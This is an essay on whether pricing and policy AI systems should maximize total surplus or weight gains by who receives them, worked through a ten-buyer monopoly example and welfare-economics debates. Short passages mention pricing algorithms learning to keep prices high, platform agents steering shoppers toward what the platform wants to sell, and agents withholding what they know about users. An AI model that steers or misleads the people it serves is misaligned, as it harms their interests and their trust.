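# Total surplus or its distribution as the objective for welfare-optimizing AI

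## Surplus, perfect price discrimination and the choice of objective

Welfare economics ranks outcomes for a group of people by how well off its members are. One of its standard measures, total surplus, adds up in money what buyers and sellers gain by trading. People who build AI systems to set prices, divide resources or advise on policy have to give each system an objective, meaning a quantity to maximize. Total surplus is an obvious candidate, since it is a single number and economists already use it to judge markets. But it counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. A system can therefore raise total surplus while giving the seller the whole increase and some of the surplus buyers had before. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the objective should account for that.

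### What buyers and sellers gain

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a good rather than go without it. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Marshall called the gap between that amount and the price "consumer's surplus". In his example, a man would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings a pound, a second if the price fell to 14 shillings, and one more at each of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 shillings. The price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds. They are worth at least 59 shillings to him and he pays 14, so his surplus is at least 45 shillings. Economists now use "consumer surplus" for the sum of these gaps over all buyers.

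Producer surplus, the seller's counterpart to consumer surplus, is the price received for each unit minus the cost of supplying it, added over all sales. It is larger than profit when there are fixed costs, such as the factory, because it doesn't subtract them. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus producer surplus. In CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, a carmaker that can build one more car for $14,400 sells it for $27,200 to someone who would have paid $34,000. The buyer gains $6,800 and the firm gains $12,800. Their combined gain of $19,600 would be the same at any price between $14,400 and $34,000, because the price only determines how they split it.

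The price affects total surplus only by determining who buys. Total surplus is greatest when everyone willing to pay more than the cost of supply gets the good. Competition among many sellers achieves this, as in the bread market of CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*. The carmaker, however, has market power, meaning it can choose its price without losing all its customers. If it charges a uniform price, the same for every buyer, it earns most by setting that price well above its cost. It then sells 32 cars when 64 would have been worth making. Economists call the forgone gains a deadweight loss.

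Surplus measures gains in money, using what buyers are willing to pay. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2026) points out that willingness to pay reflects both a buyer's taste for the good and what else the money could do for that buyer. Two people may need heating equally and still differ fivefold in what they would pay for it. Marshall wrote that a pound's worth of satisfaction matters much more to a poor man than to a rich one, and he criticised earlier statesmen for forgetting this when they designed taxes. He defended the measure on the grounds that most events economists study affect all classes in about equal proportions, so the errors roughly cancel out. That may be reasonable for a change in the price of tea, but it is a poor defence for software that sorts people by how much they would pay, because such software would partly be sorting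 them by income. CORE Econ warns students that adding up individual surpluses reveals "little about overall welfare", although the sum helps in comparing outcomes within one market.

A narrower, technical limit is that consumer surplus measures a buyer's welfare exactly only if the purchase doesn't change the value of the buyer's remaining money. Varian (1987) makes this point in *Price Discrimination* about other researchers' use of consumer surplus. The error is trivial for matches or stamps, but it may not be for rent or a course of medicine.

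Total surplus is one of several welfare functions, which are rules for combining everyone's gains and losses into one number so that outcomes can be ranked. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a paper on the goals of AI systems, describes the main types. A Rawlsian welfare function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. A utilitarian welfare function adds up everyone's utility, or well-being, with equal weight. If an extra dollar of consumption adds the same utility for every person at every income, the utilitarian sum depends only on total consumption and not on how it is distributed. Using total surplus as the objective relies on this assumption, and so gives distribution no weight.

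Korinek and Balwit note that maximizing a welfare function appeals to AI developers because training a system already consists largely of maximizing a score, and a welfare function can easily serve as that score. They also warn that a bad welfare function does social harm even when the intentions behind it are good.

### Where AI systems meet the choice

Algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews what happens when each one pursues its own seller's profit. In simulated markets, independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is also real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017. Buyers lose because some pay more and others stop buying.

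Other systems work on the buyer's side. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, can search, compare and purchase. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the shopper controls and uses across sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends out for use on its own site. The platform's agent is convenient and may know the platform better, but it may also steer the shopper toward products the platform wants to sell. The same request for a good pair of headphones can therefore benefit the shopper or the platform more, depending on who supplied the agent.

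Shahidi and colleagues also consider what happens to prices once such agents learn their users' tastes in detail. If sellers get that knowledge, they can use personalized pricing, setting different prices for different people based on data about them. Deadweight loss should then fall, because fewer willing buyers are priced out. It is unclear how the gains would be split. Buyers may benefit from offers that suit them better, or sellers may charge more to those least likely to walk away. An agent may also strategically withhold some of what it knows about its user.

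Agents that negotiate raise a different problem, because pursuing a larger share can shrink the total. Hadfield and Koh describe a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. Bargaining theorists have long known that people can gain by sending a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than they are. This has practical limits with human delegates, but a programmer can make an AI agent about as stubborn as the client likes. If both sides do this, the talks may fail, and the surplus is then lost.

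Some goods are allocated without prices. A relief agency with a fixed stock of food or cash could use software to decide which households receive it. Ranking households by willingness to pay would put the poorest near the bottom, so the agency needs another way to value each household's gain. The same question arises for a program that searches through thousands of tax schedules and must score each simulated result. If the score is total income, a schedule that takes $100 from a poor family and gives $101 to a rich one counts as an improvement.

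In each of these cases someone specifies the objective, but the system's behavior may differ from it. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot specify a reward for every contingency, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every dispute, so nobody can be certain what a trained system is optimizing. This adds to the separate problem of choosing an objective, because a designer who has settled on the right welfare function still has to get the system to follow it.

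### Whose goals the system serves

In AI research, alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the system pursues. Direct alignment means that a system's goals are consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of how it affects anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account everyone it affects.

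Two invented characters illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants unbiased results. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased anyway. Direct alignment fails because Ted does not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He succeeds, discovers that it is driving users into political camps, and leaves it running. Mark's system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it imposes an externality, which is an effect on other people that they have not agreed to and that nobody compensates them for.

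A retailer's pricing system that earns the retailer as much as possible is directly aligned. Judging its social alignment requires knowing what society wants. Korinek and Balwit start from an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of all outcomes and runs the system itself. They concede that this is unattainable, since people disagree and there is no general way to combine their rankings into one coherent ranking. They therefore use a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. A system violates social alignment when it acts against one of those comparisons. Where people are divided, the partial ranking doesn't determine what the system should do.

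This standard is more permissive than it may sound. *Aligned with Whom?* treats an AI system that wins customers from a rival as socially aligned, even though the rival is harmed, because society's norms allow competition that stays within the law and benefits consumers. A system that captures a larger share of the gains from trade with its own customers is harder to classify. A small example market shows exactly what such a system does.

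### Ten buyers and one seller

Suppose one seller faces ten buyers who each want one unit, and supplying a unit costs nothing. Three buyers would pay at most 1 dollar, four at most 2 and three at most 3. If all ten get the good, the total surplus is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 20 dollars, the most possible.

A seller who must charge everyone the same price need only consider prices of 1, 2 and 3. A price of 1.50, for example, would sell to the same seven people as a price of 2 and bring in less. The table gives the outcome at each of these three prices and, for comparison, in two other cases. One is a price of zero, which competition would produce if many sellers could supply the good at no cost. The other is perfect price discrimination, in which the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer is willing to pay.

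| Pricing | Buyers served | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price of 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Uniform price of 2 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Uniform price of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Uniform price of 0 (competition) | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Perfect price discrimination | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The seller's best uniform price is 2. Seven people buy, so the seller earns 14, and each of the three buyers who would have paid 3 keeps a surplus of 1. The three people who would have paid only 1 don't buy, which creates a deadweight loss of 3.

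If the seller instead knows the most each buyer would pay, it charges 1 to the three at the bottom, 2 to the four in the middle and 3 to the three at the top. It sells to all ten and earns 20, which eliminates both the deadweight loss and the consumer surplus. Of the 6 the seller gains, 3 is new value from the additional sales and 3 is surplus that previously went to the three buyers at the top.

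*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) treats uniform pricing and perfect discrimination as the two familiar reference points for a monopoly, and shows that other ways of sorting the same buyers into groups can divide the gains very differently. It is an old result that perfect discrimination is Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Varian gives a short proof. The seller chooses a quantity and a payment to maximize the payment minus the cost, while leaving the buyer no worse off than with no deal. If some change could help the buyer without reducing the seller's profit, the seller would already have made it and charged for it. *The behavior of a price-discriminating monopolist*, an economics tutorial from the University of Toronto, adds that the result is unlikely to be equitable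 unless the monopolist happens to be needy.

Three rows of the table have the same total surplus of 20, but buyers keep all of it in one, half in another and none in the third. A system told only to maximize total surplus has no basis for choosing among them, so in practice whoever operates it will choose. Pareto efficiency does not help, since all three outcomes are efficient. It does not even rank perfect discrimination above the uniform price of 2, because switching from the uniform price to perfect discrimination makes three people worse off. Ranking 20 above 17 requires weighing the seller's gain of 6 against the buyers' loss of 3 and treating those dollars as equal. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about whether a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another, and the market data do not provide it.

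The buyers who lose are the ones who would pay most. Each of the three at the top had a surplus of 1 and now has none. The four in the middle pay 2 under both arrangements and have no surplus under either. If the top three would pay 3 only because they are richer, the loss falls on those best able to bear it, and the remaining objection to perfect discrimination is how much the seller's owners receive. But people may also pay more because they need the good more. For a drug, the three at the top could be the sickest patients in the market, with no more money than anyone else. Augias and colleagues want market designers to favor buyers with a low willingness to pay, but accept that this amounts to redistribution only when differences in willingness to pay come mainly from differences in ability to pay.

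The three buyers at the bottom, who previously went without, now have the good, but their measured surplus is still zero. Willingness to pay is the price at which a person would be equally content to have the good or keep the money, so someone who pays exactly that much is as well off as before. The number of people served rises from seven to ten, while consumer surplus falls from 3 to zero. Giving extra weight to poor buyers' surplus adds nothing to measured welfare here, because that surplus is zero.

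That zero depends on the seller's precision. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an indifferent buyer buys, but a real seller might have to lower the price by a few cents to be sure of the sale. A seller with imperfect information will also guess too low for some people, who keep the difference, and too high for others, who don't buy. Real personalized prices rest on such estimates, so they only approximate the last row of the table.

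For most of the twentieth century, perfect price discrimination was a textbook curiosity. Arthur Pigou, who introduced the standard classification of price discrimination in 1920, thought the perfect kind "scarcely ever practicable", as Sibly (2008) reports. According to Varian, a seller can discriminate at all only if it has market power, can sort its buyers, and can stop them from reselling. If resale were possible, a buyer charged 1 in the ten-buyer market could sell to a buyer charged 3, and both would gain. To discriminate perfectly, the seller must also make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at exactly the right level. Varian says this is rare because sellers usually lack full information about what buyers want, and because the threat to end negotiations is seldom credible when a seller whose first offer fails does better to make a second. Data and prediction bear directly on the sorting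 of buyers, and software that will not haggle arguably makes the threat more credible. But neither gives a seller new market power or makes goods harder to resell.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a system that finds the prices 1, 2 and 3 and earns the seller 20 is directly aligned with the seller, but whether it is socially aligned is much less clear. The three keenest buyers agree to their purchases, which suggests that there is no externality, but nobody asked them about the change from one price to many. Korinek and Balwit count falling wages as an externality when AI displaces workers, because the harm comes through market prices, and a higher price for a keen buyer looks like the same kind of harm. But they require a system only to strike the balance that society would choose, not to avoid every externality, and society has not chosen a balance here. Some people would welcome the three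 extra sales and others would object that the seller keeps all the surplus, so the partial ranking does not settle which pricing is better and the designer still needs an objective.

There are four positions on what the objective should be. The first is to maximize total surplus and leave its distribution to taxes and transfers. The second is to weight each gain by who receives it, so that a dollar for a poor household counts for more than a dollar for a rich shareholder. The third is to maximize consumer surplus, or to keep it from falling below some floor, such as the 3 that buyers keep under the uniform price. The fourth is to reject any single total, on the ground that there is no sound way to decide by adding one person's gains to another's losses.

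## The case for maximizing total surplus and redistributing through taxes

The first position is that whoever sets prices, writes regulations or picks public projects should make the total gain as large as possible, and that taxes should determine who ends up with it. People who hold this view may want a great deal of redistribution, but they don't think prices are a good tool for it.

Maximizing total surplus and redistributing through taxes is appealing partly because of the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, explains that competitive markets can reach almost any Pareto efficient outcome if the government makes the right lump-sum transfers. These payments don't depend on anything people do, so they don't discourage work. Governments can't observe what each person is capable of earning, so they tax income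 instead, which does discourage work. Defenders of total surplus therefore have to explain why a larger total is an improvement when it leaves some people worse off, and why an income tax is still the better way to help them.

### The compensation test

By the 1930s many economists agreed with Lionel Robbins that science offers no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This made it hard to recommend policies, because almost every reform hurts somebody. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes the solution Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor wrote that to recommend repeal, an economist need only show that everyone else would still be better off after fully compensating the landowners. He considered whether to pay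 them a political question.

John Hicks built a general theory on this idea the same year. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. He argued that any sum needs weights, and that equal weights are only one choice among many. The compensation test seemed to avoid this problem because it concerns only which payments are possible. The test also gave surplus a new justification. Hicks treated consumer surplus as the money buyers would need to stay as satisfied as before if a good were no longer sold. When everyone's gains and losses in money add up to more than zero, the winners could pay the losers back in full and still be better off. Maximizing total surplus then amounts to making every change that passes what economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test.

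Perfect price discrimination passes the compensation test in the ten-buyer market. Moving from the uniform price of 2 to individual prices raises the seller's profit by 6 and costs the three top buyers 1 each. If the seller returned half of its extra 6, those three would have lost nothing, the other seven would be as well off as before, and the seller would still be 3 ahead. If the government instead taxed away the whole 6 and lost half of it to administration and avoidance, the remaining 3 would still cover the buyers' losses, although the seller would be no better off than under the uniform price. Returning to the uniform price fails the test because the buyers would gain only 3 and the seller would lose 6.

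Hicks wanted economists to count such leaks by judging a reform together with the best feasible way of compensating the losers, and rejecting it if the two together do more harm than good. But he didn't think the winners must always pay. He considered that a question of distribution, and he saw no prospect of a principle everyone could accept. He acknowledged that reformers had usually paid nobody, and so "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims".

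The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics reports that the economist Ian Little objected to the test in 1950. He argued that it would favor making the richest man in England a billion pounds richer even at the expense of the country's poorest people, as long as their combined losses were less than a billion pounds.

### Changes that pass in both directions

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the compensation test. A change can pass the test, and once it has been made, reversing it can pass too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) works through an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. A project would leave him with one unit of wheat and her with two units of cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two of either.

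The project passes because afterwards she could give him one cotton. He would have one of each, which he prefers to his original two wheat, and she would still have the one cotton she started with. But undoing the project also passes, because he could then give her one wheat. She would have one of each, which she prefers to the two cotton the project gave her, and he would still have the one wheat it left him.

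Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that this stricter test is not transitive, so B can beat A and C can beat B without C beating A. If a system compares options two at a time, its final choice could therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed a much stricter rule that requires the new situation to offer better possibilities for every way of sharing out the goods, but few real policies would meet it.

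The difficulty remains when gains are added up in money. Robin Boadway found in 1974 that the sum of people's money gains can be positive when society moves between two efficient ways of dividing the same goods, and positive again when it moves back, because relative prices differ between the two positions. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists the cases where the sums are consistent, mainly an economy with a single good and a change that leaves relative prices the same.

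Just and his coauthors think the reversal paradox has had far more influence than it deserves. Let P be the most a person would pay for a change and A the least they would accept to forgo it, both negative for someone who loses. The change passes if the sum of everyone's P is above zero, and its reversal passes if the sum of everyone's A is below zero. For normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer, A is at least as large as P for each person, so the two conditions can't both hold. This proof covers an economy with fixed production possibilities. New technology can still produce reversals if it expands what society can make of one good and shrinks what it can make of another, but Just and his coauthors argue that most projects don't do this.

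This defence is fairly convincing for a program that prices one product, since its decisions barely affect other prices. It is weaker for a system that advises on a whole country's trade or tax policy, where the main effect of a policy may be to change relative prices.

### Posner, Dworkin and the value of wealth

Total surplus is attractive largely because it requires no moral parameters, such as how much more a dollar is worth to a nurse than to a banker. Stringham, in *Kaldor-Hicks Efficiency and the Problem of Central Planning*, quotes Bryan Caplan's defence that the standard lets people judge actual institutions, for example by concluding that rent control is inefficient. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, a review of proposed US rules for analyzing regulations, wants the main estimate of net benefits to use market values, with the effects on different groups reported beside it so that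 officials can weigh the two.

Maximizing total surplus still involves a moral judgment because, by Hicks's own reasoning, counting every dollar equally is a choice of weights. The compensation test avoids that choice only by treating hypothetical payments as if they mattered as much as actual ones.

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defended maximizing wealth as a moral position. According to Ellerman (2023), Posner equated Kaldor-Hicks efficiency with maximizing wealth, and Stringham notes that he wanted judges to decide cases by this standard. In essays from 1979 and 1980, Posner argued that wealth is a better goal for the law than happiness. People usually add to society's wealth by producing something that others will pay for, so a legal system that aims to maximize wealth rewards work and voluntary exchange.

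The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied with an example in "Is Wealth a Value?" (1980). Derek has a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. This raises society's wealth by a dollar, but Dworkin denied that the result is better in any respect. He then supposed that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer still raises wealth by a dollar, even though happiness has clearly fallen.

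A defender can say that the tyrant should have let the two men trade. That is true, but it makes the moral justification depend on consent. The reply also doesn't help much with a pricing system, which may be meant to change who gets what without asking anyone.

Ellerman makes a more technical criticism, arguing that how a change divides into "efficiency" and "equity" parts depends on the unit of account. Suppose Amartya pays Derek $2.50 for the book in Dworkin's example. Measured in dollars, moving the book creates $1 of value and the payment only redistributes money. Measured in books, moving the book only redistributes, since the number of books stays the same. The payment creates the value, because $2.50 is worth 1.25 books to Derek and only 0.83 to Amartya. Leaving out the payment as "only distribution" therefore seems natural only because the analyst chose to count in money.

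### Whether gains even out

Posner answered the complaint about uncompensated losers by arguing that they had, in a sense, already consented. He reasoned that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no grievance, and that people who expect to gain from efficient rules over a lifetime likewise accept the risk that some of those rules will hurt them. Dworkin thought this confused consent with interest, since a rule may have been in a person's interest beforehand without that person ever agreeing to it.

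The expectation of gaining in the long run still matters, whether or not it counts as consent. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community made every change that passes the test and no others, almost everyone would probably be better off eventually. Simple arithmetic supports him when gains and losses fall at random. Suppose each policy gives 6 to one person in a group of ten and takes 1 from each of three others, for an average gain of 0.3 per person. After a hundred policies, the average gain is 30, and about one person in twenty is worse off than at the start.

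But the result depends on the winners and losers being random each time. If the same person wins every time and the same three lose, a hundred policies leave the winner 600 ahead and each of the three 100 behind. Personalized pricing looks more like this second case, because it transfers money from keen buyers to the owners of firms, and someone who is a keen buyer of insulin this year will be one next year. The argument suits a government making many unrelated decisions better than it suits a pricing program making one kind of decision millions of times.

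### Why redistribute through taxes

Even if nobody can count on gains evening out, using prices and public programs to redistribute can be a mistake. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* that this is true under certain conditions, however much a government cares about equality.

A government can choose between two programs that cost the same. The first benefits only a high earner, by $100, and the second benefits only a low earner, by $60. To help the low earner, the government could choose the first program, raise the high earner's taxes by $100 and pay $60 of that to the low earner. Both people would then be exactly as well off as under the second program, with $40 left over. The incentive to work would also be the same, because under either arrangement a low earner who becomes a high earner gives up $60.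 The government could then split the $40 between them and make both better off.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof does this at every level of income. Let T(z) be the tax on income z without any program, and b(z) the benefit that a program brings to people with that income. The government sets the new tax at

T′(z) = T(z) + b(z).

The tax takes back exactly what the program gives, so everyone faces the same choices as before and works the same amount. The government can then distribute the program's total benefit minus its cost as it likes. The best program is therefore the one with the largest unweighted net benefit.

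Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, applied the same reasoning to the law. In their example, an efficient liability rule leaves everyone with expected accident costs of $1,000. Courts could instead make damages depend on income, so that expected costs rise steadily from $500 for people with no income to $2,000 for people earning $100,000, or 1.5 cents for each extra dollar earned. With a 20 percent income tax as well, people would lose 21.5 cents of each extra dollar, which discourages work as much as a 21.5 percent income tax would.

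The income-based rule also leads rich people to take too much care and poor people too little, which wastes $250 per person if incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. Suppose the government restores the efficient rule, raises the tax rate to 21.5 percent and increases the payment to people with no income from $2,000 to $2,500. Everyone has as much left as before and the same incentive to work, but revenue per person rises from $8,000 to $8,250 because the efficient rule avoids the $250 of waste.

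According to the double-distortion argument, any redistribution discourages earning, because people who earn more get less from it. Redistributing through a legal rule also distorts the activity the rule governs.

Prices that rise with income act like an income tax. Suppose an online grocer charged households earning $60,000 $400 a year more than households earning $20,000 for the same goods. Each extra dollar of earnings between those levels would cost a household one cent in higher prices, like a one-point rise in income tax. The price gap would also change what people buy, which the tax would not. Kaplow and Shavell similarly prefer an income tax to a tax on yachts, because the yacht tax also distorts how much yachting people do. They prefer the yacht tax to an inefficient liability rule for yacht owners, because the rule distorts how owners sail as well.

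The argument also counts against some pricing that raises total surplus. If a seller's prices rise with its customers' earnings, those customers face the same penalty for earning more, and the money goes to the seller's owners instead of the poor. A system that measures surplus only in the seller's market will miss the resulting loss, which arises in the labor market. The size of that loss depends on whether customers notice that earning more raises the prices they pay. Kaplow and Shavell saw no reason to think that people would underestimate a hidden tax more often than overestimate it. Their view seems doubtful for prices set by an algorithm, since shoppers who don't know that their income affects the price can't respond to the penalty.

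### What purchases reveal

A theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976 supports the tax argument. It assumes that people differ only in how much they can earn, and that the amount they work doesn't affect how they choose among goods. Under these assumptions, a government with a well-designed income tax gains nothing by also taxing or subsidizing particular goods, however much weight it gives to the poor. Because everyone has the same tastes, the government can't learn anything from a person's purchases that it doesn't already know from their income.

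Kaplow and Shavell accept one exception. Taxing goods that go with leisure and subsidizing goods that go with work can offset some of the income tax's discouragement of work. The exception depends on how a good relates to leisure, not on whether rich people buy it. Hylland and Zeckhauser identify a more damaging exception, which is that no income tax can even out the difference when a program benefits some people more than others with the same income.

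The ten-buyer market may well be such a case. If the three top buyers are the richest, a tax cut at high incomes could return the 1 that each lost. If they are the sickest patients, with ordinary incomes, any tax cut that reaches them also goes to healthy people who earn the same. The seller knows who the three are because it set their prices, but the tax office does not.

In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) worked out when the theorem still holds if people differ in tastes as well as earning ability. An income tax is still enough on its own if three conditions are met. A person's tastes must not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them. The weight the government puts on each person's welfare must depend only on their earning ability. And tastes must be statistically independent of ability, so that what someone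 buys can't be used to infer what they could earn. If any of these conditions fails, the best policy can include intervening in the market for goods.

The first condition is very hard to meet. If two people earn the same but one needs a lot of healthcare, that person has less left for everything else after paying for treatment, so an extra dollar helps them more. Doligalski and colleagues show that an income tax alone falls short whenever tastes differ and further consumption is worth less the more a person already has, which is true of most people and most goods.

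In the model, the government should make small amounts of such a good cheaper, which helps people with low incomes and high needs. It should tax large amounts, which only people with earnings can afford, and use the revenue to help pay for the subsidy. If it cares only about people with low earning ability, it should price additional units at high quantities as a profit-maximizing monopolist would. When the second or third condition fails, the rule is simpler. The government should tax a good if its buyers are on average the people it least wants to help, and subsidize it if they are the people it most wants to help. The exact solutions assume that people either earn a fixed high income or can't work at all, so they are a better guide to whether to tax or subsidize than to how much.

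Hylland and Zeckhauser also make a political assumption, that the government sets taxes and programs in a single decision. They concede that if the two decisions were completely independent, a group that wants redistribution should pursue it in both. The designer of a pricing system is close to that situation, since nobody consults the designer about tax rates. Whether legislatures use taxes to offset the system's effects on distribution is an empirical question.

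### What a designer would build

A designer who accepts the argument can write the objective in one line. For each potential buyer i, let v be willing­ness to pay, p the price, and q equal to 1 if the person buys and 0 if not. Let c be the cost of supplying one unit. Adding consumer surplus to producer surplus gives

W = Σ qᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) + Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − c) = Σ qᵢ(vᵢ − c).

The price cancels out, because every dollar a buyer pays is a dollar the seller receives.

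A system that maximizes W doesn't need to know anyone's income or use distributional weights, and it may need little other data. If it sets one public price, it doesn't need to know anyone's willingness to pay. At a price of c, everyone who values the good at more than its cost will buy, and W is as large as possible. If the seller also has fixed costs to recover, a price of c would lose money. The designer must then require revenue to cover total costs, and the system has to estimate demand to meet that requirement while reducing W as little as possible. A system that rations a scarce good without a price needs an estimate of v for every applicant.

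AI shopping agents may make those estimates less reliable. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) models an agent whose objective differs from the welfare of the person it acts for. If such an agent does the buying, its offers reflect its own objective and may differ from what the person would pay.

In the ten-buyer market, W can be 20 whether buyers keep all of the surplus or none of it. If the operator adds even a slight reward for profit, the system will move toward the prices that leave buyers with nothing, and W will not fall. Supporters of this objective don't regard that as a fault, because they expect taxes to correct the division. Taxes can do so only if someone knows how the gains were divided. Kaplow and Shavell, who want legal rules to ignore distribution, still want analysts to study it so that the people who set taxes know what to correct. A designer who follows them would leave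 income out of the objective and have the system report who gained and who lost.

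## The case for weighting gains by who receives them

Economists now call Marshall's point about rich and poor the diminishing marginal utility of income, meaning each additional dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. Supporters of distributional weights would account for this by multiplying each person's monetary gain or loss by a number that is larger for poorer people, then adding up the results.

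Weighting can express a preference for equality, but it doesn't have to. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, presents it as a way to correct a biased measurement, because willingness to pay understates what an improvement is worth to a poor household. Even someone who cares only about maximizing total wellbeing would therefore need weights.

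### From utility to a weight

The usual derivation assumes that everyone gets the same utility from the same income, and that utility depends on income y as follows:

u(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1 − ε).

One more dollar then adds y^(−ε) to utility. The parameter ε is the inequality aversion, which sets how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If income goes up by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar goes down by about ε percent. (At ε = 1 the formula for u(y) would divide by zero, and economists use the logarithm of income instead.) Dividing the value of a dollar at income y by its value at the median income m gives the distributional weight:

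w = (y/m)^(−ε).

With an inequality aversion of 1.4, a dollar has a weight of 2.64 for someone on half the median income, 1 at the median and 0.14 at four times the median. The tax schedule that takes $100 from a poor family at half the median and gives $101 to a rich one at four times the median therefore lowers the weighted total by about $249.

These weights cancel the effect of income on willingness to pay. Suppose a small purchase would add the same utility to two people's lives, one on the median income and one on half of it. For every dollar the first would pay, the second would pay only 38 cents. Multiplying that 38 cents by the second person's weight of 2.64 gives about a dollar, so the two gains count equally. Any difference that remains after weighting comes from how much each person wants or needs the good.

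When inequality aversion is zero, everyone's gains have a weight of 1 and the objective is total surplus. As inequality aversion increases, the poorest person's gains come to far outweigh everyone else's, and the ranking of outcomes approaches the Rawlsian one.

### Weights in the ten-buyer market

Compared with the uniform price of 2, perfect price discrimination gives the seller's owners 6 more and costs the three top buyers 1 each, so only the weights on these two groups matter. If a dollar has weight wₛ for the owners and w_b for the top buyers, the weighted gain is 6wₛ − 3w_b. Perfect discrimination is therefore better only if a dollar to the owners counts more than half as much as a dollar to the top buyers.

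With the standard formula, this condition holds if the owners' income is less than 2^(1/ε) times the top buyers' income. At an aversion of ε = 1.4, perfect discrimination fails once the owners earn more than 1.64 times what those buyers earn.

| Inequality aversion | Weight at half the median | Weight at the median | Weight at four times the median | Owners' income, as a multiple of the top buyers', above which perfect discrimination fails |
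|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.64 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.41 |

The incomes of a publicly traded company's owners are hard to determine. Acland calculated the average weight on a dollar taken from US shareholders. It was 0.45 for households that own shares, which are usually thought of as well off. For all owners together it was 1.03, about the same as for a household on the median income, because nonprofits such as university endowments hold almost 40 percent of US shares. He assumed that the benefits of nonprofits' work spread evenly over the population, which gives their dollars an average weight of 2.04 because the very high weights of the poorest households raise the average.

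If only households owned the seller, perfect discrimination would fail under a weighted objective whenever the top buyers earned less than about 1.1 times the median. With the average weight of 1.03, it would fail only if they earned less than about 60 percent of the median. The result could therefore depend on who benefits from university endowments.

### Weights in US and UK policy

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews federal regulations and tells agencies in Circular A-4 how to compare benefits with costs. Its 2023 revision let agencies weight the effects on each income group, using the formula above and an inequality aversion of 1.4. According to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), OMB issued the final revision in November 2023, rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version.

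Agencies had little time to use the weights. Acland worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and took part in what he describes as the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It covered a proposed rule on testing cosmetics that contain talc for asbestos. Manufacturers would pass some of the cost of testing on to consumers, so the analysts used records of household purchases to estimate who would pay.

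Weights can change the result even when the same group both pays and benefits. The consumers who would pay most for the talc rule were poorer, on average, than those who would benefit most, so a dollar of cost to consumers had an average weight of 1.96 and a dollar of benefit 1.40. A rule that gives consumers $10 million in benefits for $9 million in costs would pass without weights but fail with these, because its weighted benefits would be about $14 million and its weighted costs about $17.6 million.

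In other cases weighting changes little. The unweighted benefits of a proposed rule to protect workers from heat were 1.18 times the costs, and Acland found that weighting raised the ratio only to 1.29. He had expected a larger effect, but most workers exposed to heat don't live in very poor households.

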